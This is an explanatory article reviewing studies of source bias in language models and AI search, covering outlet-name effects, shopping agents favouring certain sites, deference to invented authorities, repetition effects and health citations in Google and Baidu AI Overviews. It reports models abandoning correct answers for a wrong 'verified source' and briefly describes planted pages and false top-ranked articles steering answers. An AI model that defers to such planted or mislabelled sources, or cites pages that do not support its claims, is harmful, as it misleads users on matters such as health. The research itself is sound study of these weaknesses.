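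The three versions of the experiment can also separate the effects of the text and the name. If T is the tilt due to the text and N the tilt due to the names, and the two simply add up, then:

Real names: T + N
Names hidden: T
Names swapped: T − N

Suppose a model scores 9 with real names and 2 with the names hidden. The effect of the names, N, is then 7, and swapping them should lower the score by another 7, to −5. Dai and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with the score falling about as far from hidden to swapped names as from real to hidden ones. Scores usually still leaned slightly left with the names hidden, so the text had some effect, but less than the names did.

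These experiments suggest that a model that rarely cites right-leaning outlets may still be willing to cite a right-leaning argument under another outlet's name. But the swaps don't show that models favour outlets *because of* their politics. The right-leaning group in the test with invented stories includes Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times, which a model could avoid for their reputation for inaccuracy, especially as the prompts asked about journalistic standards. Swapping names only between left- and right-leaning outlets with the same accuracy rating would help to separate the effect of politics from that of reliability.

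Models associate outlets with political positions. GPT-4o identified an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name, but it was right only 64% of the time from an article's text, where guessing would give 50%. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) found that a name can also change how a model judges an article's slant. Models judged the same article to be further to the right when it carried a right-leaning outlet's name, and the effect was strongest for articles with little slant of their own. It also appeared with invented outlets such as the "Millennial Times", so models react to how a name sounds as well as to what they have learned about an outlet.

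Conventional retrieval programs, which match a question to documents by words or meaning, returned nearly the same results when Dai and colleagues swapped the outlets' names. This source preference therefore seems to arise mainly when a language model selects from the sources a search has fetched.

To explain the models' rankings of outlets, Khan and colleagues searched ten training datasets for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. This rules out only the crude explanation that models favor the outlets that appear most often with the phrase, because the count doesn't distinguish praise of an outlet's standards from criticism. A better test would classify the documents' claims about each outlet, but it would still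 be indirect because the companies haven't published these models' training data.

### Telling a model to ignore the name

In the AllSides experiment, an instruction to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article barely reduced the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and in some cases increased it. Dai and colleagues tried asking for unbiased answers and citations, and separately tried telling the model to analyse each document for political bias before answering. Both instructions increased the tilt in nearly every case.

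Nobody has established why, but there are two plausible reasons. A model may not treat reputation as a bias. If it associates the BBC with neutrality, a request for an unbiased source could make it more likely to choose the BBC. The name may also affect how the model reads the article. When Park and Kim asked for judgements of slant, the outlet's name had more than three times as much influence in two models as the average word or word fragment. An instruction to consider only the text may not work if the name has already changed how the model interprets it.

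A longer prompt did better on that task. Park and Kim had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite a prompt, using a score that combined the size of the name's effect with how often it matched the outlet's known leaning. The final prompt was more than five times as long as the original and gave the model a structured way to assess the article. On Qwen2.5-72B, the score fell from 0.529 to 0.279. On Gemma 2 27B, the same prompt cut the size of the effect by more than half, but the remaining effect matched the outlet's leaning nearly as often as before. The models judged an article's slant and did not choose what to cite, so it is unclear whether this approach would change citations.

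Prompts worked better when they gave a model something specific to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when Khan and colleagues told it to prioritise price. When they told it to prioritise delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69% of the time, up from 54%. For news, a rule like "prefer the article that links to the original document" might therefore work better than a request to be fair to all outlets. But none of these studies tested such a rule on news, and the Amazon sellers were mostly unknown, so the prompt didn't have to overcome a strong reputation.

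Removing outlets' names would be more reliable than asking a model to ignore them. Dai and colleagues advise against removing them, because names help a model tell reputable journalism from unverified sites. Without them, an assistant would have more trouble spotting a fake local newspaper.

### Agents that choose from real search results

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the items. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether source preferences also affect agents that run their own searches. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The model wrote a query, received up to ten results (each with a title, a short extract and a web address), and selected those worth showing to the user.

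Because real results differ in quality, the researchers compared only results from different sites that met exactly the same user requirements. A separate model, which saw neither web addresses nor site names, judged which requirements each result met. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they estimated how many percentage points more or less often a model selected a site's results than an average site's.

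Each of the 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. All of them favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. On the study's 12 highlighted sites, Qwen3.5-27B's scores were on average 19 points from zero, compared with 12 for the older and slightly larger Qwen2.5-32B. The models include recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and superseded ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Many are small or built for low cost, and the study doesn't show how the largest commercial models behave.

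The researchers also looked at pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. If a user wanted a machine-washable blue shirt, for instance, both listings might mention the colour but only one might say the shirt is machine-washable. The table gives the median across models and types of request, counting only cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two results.

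| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Agent selected the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Agents chose the worse of two results about two-thirds of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. Being avoided usually mattered more than being preferred. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse result 78% of the time when it came from a neutral site and the better one came from an avoided site. It chose the worse result 30% of the time when that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a neutral site.

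The 68% probably overstates how often the agents made a bad choice. Among the 20 most common sites in the shopping results, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo, none of which is mainly a shop. A video about the right shirt may match more of the user's requirements than a Walmart listing does, but someone who wants to buy a shirt may still be better off with the listing. The judging model could check the colour and the fabric, but no requirement covered whether the user could buy the shirt on that page.

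Song and colleagues tested the effect of a site's name by removing site names from the text and swapping the web addresses on pairs of results that met the same requirements. The same result was more likely to be selected with a preferred site's address in every model and every type of request. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 2.5 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a product's chance of selection rose from about 37% with an avoided site's address to 63% with a preferred one.

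Swapping addresses shows that the address matters, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about videos, because the agent can also use an address to guess what kind of page to expect. Comparisons between similar businesses, such as Booking.com and Expedia, are stronger evidence of a preference for particular brands.

### Two possible causes

Song and colleagues propose that training can teach a model to judge a result by its source's name. If one site's results are usually better, a model that learns from examples of good and bad choices may start to favour that site without checking each result.

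Researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from shops with made-up names, such as Kelto and Varnis, using a standard method that rewards choosing the better product. The better product always met one more requirement than the other, but the researchers controlled how often it carried the name Kelto. They then tested the models on pairs in which both products met the same requirements, so the name should have made no difference. Models that had seen Kelto on the better product 80% of the time chose Kelto in 70 to 75% of these pairs. Those that had seen it on the better product 20% of the time chose it in 25 to 29%, and those trained on an even split stayed close to 50%.

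The same method could weaken an existing preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54 to 63% of the time. Training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time brought that to between 50 and 52%. This is promising, but a developer would have to know which sources to balance and have reliable judgements of which item was better, and those judgements are harder to get for news than for shirts.

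The experiment shows that training can create a source preference, but not that commercial models acquired theirs this way. Sites whose results met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, which is some indirect support. In shopping, the correlation was 0.78 across each model's 20 most common sites. A similar process could affect news if the people or models that grade answers tend to reward those based on Reuters, but nobody has tested this.

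The other proposed cause is missing information. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. The agent chose Walmart over eBay partly because of "typical Walmart pricing". To test whether such assumptions strengthen the preference, the researchers gave five models pairs of products, each with one product from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. They added the same acceptable price to both products or changed the model's instructions.

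| Model | Chose the preferred site | Same price added to both | Told that the site says nothing about price | Told that the avoided site is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Adding the price helped the two 8-billion-parameter models much more than the others. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred site 94% of the time, so the missing price can't have been the main cause of its choices. Telling the models that the site had no bearing on price had almost no effect, much like the instructions to ignore outlets' names.

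Telling the models that the shopping site they avoided was usually cheap worked better, but it is an odd remedy. It replaces one assumption about the site with another that may be false, and whoever writes the instruction must already know which site the model avoids. The equivalent for news would be telling an assistant that a particular newspaper is unusually accurate, which would favor that newspaper over others.

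Supplying the missing facts is a sounder approach. The agents in this study could see only titles, extracts and web addresses. An assistant that reads the whole page should need to assume less about the source, although the results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that this wouldn't always be enough.

### When the name is good evidence

It can be rational to prefer one source over another. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable. That depends on what the model can check for itself.

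Suppose two newspapers disagree about what a court decided, and exactly one of them is right. Newspaper A gets 90% of such reports right and newspaper B gets 70%, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of A are:

(0.9 × 0.3) : (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 : 0.07

A is therefore about 79% likely to be right. An assistant that can read only the two reports should lean towards A, and ignoring the names would make it less accurate.

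Now suppose the assistant can open the ruling, which it reads correctly 99% of the time, and the ruling appears to support B. That divides the odds that A is right by 99, which lowers the probability to about 4%. The newspapers' records still count, but the document outweighs them. An assistant that kept siding with A would be giving far too much weight to reputation.

By this standard, some of the preferences in these experiments are defensible. A short news story can't show whether the reporter called anyone to confirm it, and an abstract can't show how carefully reviewers examined the data. The name of a newspaper or journal is some evidence of both. It also makes sense to give the NEJM's name more weight on a health paper than on a computer vision paper. But the editor's prompt also called for a well-written, informative story, and the name should have mattered less for those qualities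 because a model could judge them from the text.

Other results are hard to defend. Models gave an outlet's age different weight depending on whether the prompt stated its age or its founding year, although both give the same information. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no author was given. When the researchers attributed the statements to Chinese authors, all four models agreed with them less, even though an author's nationality is weak evidence of whether a statement is true. DeepSeek's model showed the largest drop.

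GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that gaps like this could help impostors. A site with a respectable-sounding name might benefit from a reputation it never earned, and a real institution could lose the benefit of its own if the model doesn't recognise its account.

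Reputation can also be counted twice. A search engine may already rank well-known sites higher, and a model that then favours those sites because they are well known gives their reputation more weight than the evidence justifies. Song and colleagues add that if developers train future models on the choices agents make now, this preference could grow stronger even if the favoured sites have not improved.

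## Experiments that set agencies, newspapers and individuals against each other

Experiments with real outlets can't show whether models trust newspapers in general more than government registries or strangers on social media, because each real name has its own reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) therefore invented the sources, the facts in dispute, and the people and places those facts concerned. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

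### Measuring a preference between invented sources

In one example, a model receives two tables about a fictional woman called Sarah Kim and has to pick her date of birth. The tables agree on her job, height and eye colour, but one says she was born on 15 October 1986 and the other on 14 August 1987. One table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a social media user with a name like @AthleticRecess3286. The model can't have learned the answer in training and both dates are plausible, so the sources are its only basis for choosing.

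Models may still lean towards one answer for irrelevant reasons, such as its position. The researchers therefore asked each question with and without the sources' names and took the difference:

Source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

P is the probability the model gives answer A, divided by the total probability it gives A and B. Suppose that, without sources, a model gives the 1986 date a raw probability of 0.57 and the 1987 date 0.38. P is then 0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 0.60. If P rises to 0.78 when the 1986 date is attributed to the registry and the 1987 date to the user, the model's preference for the registry is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

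The researchers also reversed the order of the tables. A model that tends to pick the first table might now give the 1986 date 0.40 without the source names and 0.62 with them, a preference of 22 points. The average across both orders is 20 points. In this example, the names change the model's answer only in the reversed order, so a source preference doesn't always affect what a user would read.

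### Institutions above individuals

Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, all 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having no source. When two kinds of source conflicted, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last.

The models largely agreed on this order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.74, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.72 between two models' rankings. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual, compared with about two expected by chance. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt in three ways, although after one of those changes only nine models put both institutions on top.

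The ranking doesn't show how far apart the sources are, and the gaps can be small. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, the preference for a government agency was about 30 points over a table with no source, but only 3 points over a social media user.

Government agencies may also have had an advantage in this test. The researchers chose agencies to suit the subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person, while the newspapers had general names like the "Herald". A registry is a good source for a date of birth, so favouring it may reflect its relevant expertise rather than deference to government. A fairer test would include agencies with no connection to the fact, such as a fisheries board reporting a person's date of birth.

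### Circulation, titles and the option to decline

All the models favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. A newspaper's circulation is weak evidence that it has a birth date right, so this looks more like a preference for popularity than for accuracy.

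Academic titles had little effect. Most models only slightly favoured "Prof. Evan Mason" over "Mr. Jared Baker", although earlier research found that people find someone more credible if they have a title. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or thing in question. If commercial models share that preference, the scarcity of local papers in ChatGPT's answers about British towns probably has more to do with which pages it retrieves than with which sources it favours.

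The researchers then gave the models the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered. When neither table had a source, this was the only justified answer, since nothing favoured either date. Yet only one model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it a probability above 50%, and eight gave it less than 10%. When the sources were named, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before, so the preferences weren't just a result of forcing the models to choose.

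### Repetition

In the next test, Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with a conflicting table from social media users. They varied the number of users and how many times the users' table appeared.

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
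| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Adding a second user made little difference unless the table appeared again. Showing one user's table twice was enough to reverse the ranking, although the repetition added no evidence. The ranking also reversed when the repeated table had no source.

This is nearly the opposite of how the evidence should count. Suppose a registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and one of two dates must be correct. If one user contradicts the registry, the registry is about 89% likely to be right. If a second user independently agrees with the first, that probability falls to 78%. If the first user instead posts the same thing again, the probability should stay at 89%.

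Dozens of websites can carry the same press release or the same false claim. Removing exact duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but copies on the web often differ in wording, and some pages that look like copies contain independent reporting. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but it restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

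Repeating a claim doesn't always make a system accept it, though, because the system has to read the repetitions first. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small invented webs in which several independent articles supported each true claim. When they put one false article at the top of the search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model could have kept searching and reading, but the systems tested rarely searched further when sources conflicted.

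Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the repetition effect out of Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when the table appeared once. A second part of the training objective kept the copy close to the original when nothing was repeated. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users, to see whether the training would carry over to other kinds of source.

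| Comparison | Repetition effect, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 to 9.6 points | 29.6 to 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 points | 3.4 to 9.1 points |

The study's headline figures, which are that the method cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference, both come from the first row. In the second row, the preference for government nearly tripled, so the method changed the model's ranking as well as protecting it from repetition. The "after" figures also reflect an instruction to assess the sources' credibility. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single small model.

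### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

Schuster and colleagues invented conflicts that had no correct answer, so their results can't show how often deference to a source leads a model into error. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that the models had already answered correctly and asked them again with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of these questions.

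They also tested what happened when a user who claimed to be a domain expert endorsed the wrong answer. Developers already try to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If deference to sources were the same weakness, that work would probably reduce it too.

| Model | Correct answers changed by the source | Increase in wrong answers, source (points) | Increase in wrong answers, user (points) |
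|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 | 15.2 |

The user's claim had almost no effect on the three commercial models at the top of the table, yet two of them often followed the source. A model that resists a mistaken user may therefore still follow a mistaken document. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the source was "verified" while the user was only "pretty sure". In the open-weight models, hedged notes from a source changed fewer answers than "verified" ones. Gemini's result leaves out more than a fifth of its responses, which the researchers couldn't score automatically.

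Kumar and Chopra looked for the same distinction inside three open-weight models. They found one pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's, then removed one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. The effects overlapped more in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern cut agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. The two kinds of deference seem partly separate, so developers should test for both.

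A related intervention cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. However, the researchers didn't check whether the model could still learn from a correct source. If it couldn't, the intervention might do more harm than good, since people use search partly to correct a model's wrong or outdated information.

### Health claims and the WHO's name

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) included a real institution, the World Health Organization (WHO), whereas the "verified source" in the previous study had no name or reputation. Four models (GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 9B) rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own view. The researchers attributed that statement to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO,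 and varied the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The model then rated the original claim again.

When the opposing statement was attributed to the WHO, the models moved on average one to two points towards agreeing with clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. However, Qwen never moved towards agreeing with the claims about vaccines or 5G under any combination of source and evidence, so its shift must have come from the claims about genetically modified food and the flavour enhancer MSG.

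On another group of claims, the WHO's name moved the models in the other direction, by three points in Llama's case. These claims were broadly defensible but too absolute, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day brings no more benefit than 7,500. In both groups, the WHO's name was always on the opposing statement, so the models moved towards what the WHO had supposedly said. The paper's appendix calls the second shift a "backfire", while its main text correctly counts it as persuasion.

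The main text also describes the models as immune to the clearly false claims. That conclusion depends on how it measures persuasion:

Trust elasticity = shift towards the opposing statement ÷ (source level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4, so the divisor for the WHO with a large trial is 16. A two-point shift then scores 0.125, which looks close to zero. An answer that moved from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" would still be a rejection of the claim, but a much less confident one for a user asking about vaccines.

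If the WHO really had announced such a finding after a large trial, a shift of one or two points would be reasonable. Official bodies sometimes change their position, as one did on vaccines and autism, so an assistant can't dismiss every surprising statement. The models in this study couldn't check whether the WHO had said it, but an assistant with web search could look for the statement on the WHO's site.

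### How far the results carry over to commercial assistants

Schuster and colleagues tested smaller, older models than those behind today's main assistants, and required them to answer with a single letter, without reasoning or searching. Today's assistants probably share the preference for institutions over anonymous individuals, because it was consistent across the tested models and commercial models learn from much the same kind of text. The size of the preference is much less certain. Grok and Gemini responded so differently to the same "verified source" that no single figure could describe all commercial models. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, found that swapped prestige labels still influenced leading commercial models, though less than they influenced small open ones.

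Experiments with invented sources show how models treat a type of institution, but users encounter specific, real institutions. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A model could likewise trust government agencies in general but distrust a particular government.

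An experiment with real news sites suggests that models make poor use of the information they have about reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that one of 132 real news sites had given a different figure. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

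This seems to conflict with the strong preferences among real outlets in the earlier name-swapping experiments, but those models chose between two outlets side by side, whereas these had to decide how far to trust a single outlet. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability first, their ratings correlated with expert scores at 0.41, and the models then gave reliability more weight. An assistant may therefore be able to identify a site as unreliable and still accept its figure unless something prompts it to consider the source.

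Real pages also contain explanations and evidence, which the tables about Sarah Kim left out. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a number. When one source made a claim that none of the others supported, GPT-5.4 called that source the most credible 36% of the time if it gave no method, 100% if it gave a plausible method and valid statistics, and 98% if it gave the same method with impossible statistics. One of the impossible results had a margin of error far too narrow for its sample, an error every model could usually spot when it reviewed the claim alone. Commercial assistants may therefore give a page as much credit for sounding rigorous as for the institution behind it.

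Checking the original evidence may matter more than the status of whoever reports it. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated companies, had one agent report the same wrong conclusion to another under different job titles. The outcome depended on whether the second agent opened the underlying records, not on whether the report came from a vice-president or an intern. But some subjects have little reliable coverage to check against. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, planted single pages on such subjects, and the pages' content or links appeared in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

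A better test of commercial assistants would measure both useful and harmful deference. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce errors without retraining, proposes asking the same question with a true update, with a plausible false update and with insufficient evidence. Researchers would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. Gemini's 0.6% in the trivia test would be much less impressive if the model also ignored correct sources.

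## Health answers on Google and Baidu, and citations to the owner's own sites

Most models in those experiments trusted an official agency over an unknown individual. But on real health questions, Google's AI Overviews cited a video site more often than any health agency. Zha and Chang compared the AI Overviews of Google and Baidu, China's leading search engine, in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026). They chose 12 topics, including diabetes, abortion and acupuncture, and took the ten most-searched questions on each in May 2026. They put the 120 questions to Google in English from 11 countries and in a local language from four of those, and to Baidu in Chinese. The 1,920 searches produced 11,944 citations.

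### YouTube and Baidu's own services

In the United States, Google's overviews cited YouTube most often, ahead of the Mayo Clinic (a large non-profit hospital group), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the WHO. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns YouTube. Baidu's overviews most often cited Bohe, an independent medical information site, followed by Baidu's encyclopedia, Baike, and other Baidu services such as its publishing platform Baijiahao. Zha and Chang conclude that both companies steer users towards their own sites.

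The YouTube result is less bad than it sounds, because a domain does not reliably identify the institution behind the content. Zha and Chang also list the 11 YouTube channels that Google's overviews cited most across all the English searches. Six belong to hospitals or health systems: Mass General Brigham (53 citations), Temple Health (48), UC Davis Health (37), Toronto's University Health Network (34), the Cleveland Clinic (32) and Canada's Horizon Health Network (25). They received two-thirds of the 343 citations on the list. But the list also includes the Infographics Show, a general-interest channel with no medical credentials, with 20 citations.

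A count by domain therefore groups a teaching hospital's videos with the Infographics Show's under YouTube. It also splits the Cleveland Clinic's citations between its own site and its videos. The Mayo Clinic, the most-cited medical institution in the American searches, doesn't appear among the top channels. A hospital that wants Google's overviews to cite it may now need to do well on YouTube, where Alphabet sets the rules and sells the advertising.

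YouTube could be the most-cited domain without Google favouring it, because it might do equally well in ordinary search. Zha and Chang didn't collect ordinary results, but SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing software, did so in Germany, in a study presented in Deda (2026), *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*. YouTube came first among the sources in AI Overviews but 11th in the ordinary results, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. That difference is better evidence of a shift towards YouTube than the American ranking is. Still, YouTube received only 4.43% of all citations from 50,807 searches, according to TechSpot. Google replied that AI Overviews surface good content in any format, and that health authorities and licensed doctors publish on YouTube. The channel list supports the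 second point, at least for the most-cited channels.

Baidu's overviews usually cited fewer sources than Google's. Google produced an overview for only about 42% of questions on traditional Chinese medicine, compared with about 90% for common conditions. Baidu produced overviews for these traditional medicine questions more often but cited about one source on average, so a single site could be the only authority a reader saw. Its answers were more supportive of these treatments and gave clearer safety warnings. Baidu's answers were in Chinese and Google's in this comparison were in English, so the differences may come from the language and the available pages as well as from the companies.

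### Domestic sources and the language of the question

Zha and Chang also measured how often Google's overviews cited sources from the country where the search took place.

| Country | Domestic share, question in English | Domestic share, question in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2% | – |
| Britain | 41.3% | – |
| United States | 33.7% | – |
| Canada | 27.7% | – |
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
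| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Norway | 8.5% | – |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| India | 2.3% | – |
| Nigeria | 0.2% | – |

The domestic share depended heavily on the language of the question. In South Korea, it was more than 13 times as high in Korean as in English. This is expected, since most Korean-language health pages come from South Korea, but it means that two neighbours who ask the same question in different languages can get advice from different countries. A foreign worker in Seoul who searches in English will see mostly American or international advice.

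The low figures don't all matter equally. Few Norwegians need to ask about their blood pressure in English, and Zha and Chang didn't test Norwegian. English is an official language in both India and Nigeria, however, and many people there use it for exactly this kind of search. Searching in Hindi or Hausa might bring up more local sources, but the study didn't include those languages either. (The authors describe the second set of questions as being in each country's main native language, but they list translations only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The Malaysian and Singaporean questions were therefore probably in Chinese, which isn't Malaysia's official language.)

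Foreign health advice is often fine. High blood pressure is the same condition in Lagos and Boston, and an American hospital may have the clearest page on it. But abortion law, the drugs a clinic stocks and emergency numbers vary by country, so a page that is accurate for Americans can mislead a Nigerian reader. Relying on a few American institutions also exposes readers elsewhere to political changes in the United States, such as the one that led the CDC to revise its page on vaccines and autism.

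The percentages are rough because Zha and Chang identified a source's country from the end of its web address. A page counted as Indian, for example, only if its address ended in .in, so an Indian hospital with a .com address counted as foreign. A British shop selling supplements from a .uk address counted as domestic. Outside the United States, every YouTube video counted as foreign, including those from the two Canadian health systems. American sites rarely use a national suffix, so Zha and Chang counted .gov and .edu addresses and four named institutions as domestic. The US figure of 33.7% therefore leaves out American companies such as WebMD and isn't comparable with Australia's 48.2%.

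Some of the differences are too large for local sites with other suffixes to explain. At about six citations per search, Nigeria's 0.2% amounts to one or two citations in total. To match Canada's share, Nigeria would have needed more than 130 citations to local sites with other suffixes for every one with .ng. India would have needed 11 for every one with .in, which is still a lot but more plausible. The evidence for the language effect is stronger, because the same counting rule applied to both sets of questions in each country.

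Zha and Chang suggest two reasons for the gaps: smaller countries may have fewer prominent health sites, or Google's system may be more likely to select internationally known ones. Their data can't show which explanation is right. They also report that questions about HIV, diabetes and depression drew more local sources than questions about cancer. But by their description, that test counted American and international institutions as well as local ones, so it seems to show which topics led to recognised institutions rather than to domestic ones.

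### AI Overviews against the ordinary results

A health agency's visibility on Google used to depend on its place in the ranked results, which Google designed to favour credible medical sources. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Overviews also favour such sources. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and compared each overview's sources with the top five ordinary results. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and those overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results.

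| Domain | Share of AI Overview citations | Share of top five ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (nih.gov) | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| CDC | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| NHS (nhs.uk) | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ubie Health | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic, CDC and NHS together made up about 20% of the ordinary results but 13% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the three commercial sites at the bottom of the table made up 3.5% of the results and 5.1% of the citations. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews favour commercial publishers at the expense of academic and government sources. The biggest official domain, nih.gov, doesn't fit that pattern, although it covers everything from advice for patients to research papers on PubMed.

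Some of the shift may come from the length of the lists. Overviews that cited anything had 8.5 sources on average, and a list of eight or nine will usually go further down the rankings than a list of five. The overviews linked to the Mayo Clinic and the CDC more often than the top five results did (929 times against 839 for the Mayo Clinic, and 689 against 495 for the CDC), but alongside more sources. Comparing the overviews with the top eight or nine results would show how much of the shift remains. The researchers also excluded videos from both lists, so the table leaves out the source that came first in Zha and Chang's count.

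The researchers judged quality by having a program check each page for six features, such as a credentialed author, a visible date and a disclosure of funding or advertising. The pages cited by the overviews scored lower on four of the six and about the same on the other two. All the differences were small, and the largest was for "authority". A page could pass the authority check by coming from a government or academic publisher, so that difference partly repeats the finding about domains.

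The bigger problem was the match between the answers and their sources. The researchers used a classifier, a model that judges whether a page supports a statement, on 12,175 statements with citations. It found support for 47.1%. When people checked 100 statements, however, the classifier turned out to be too strict. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers corrected for this:

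Corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The cited pages supported about 57% of the statements, though with only 100 human judgements the true figure could be anywhere from 45 to 69%. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Another 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

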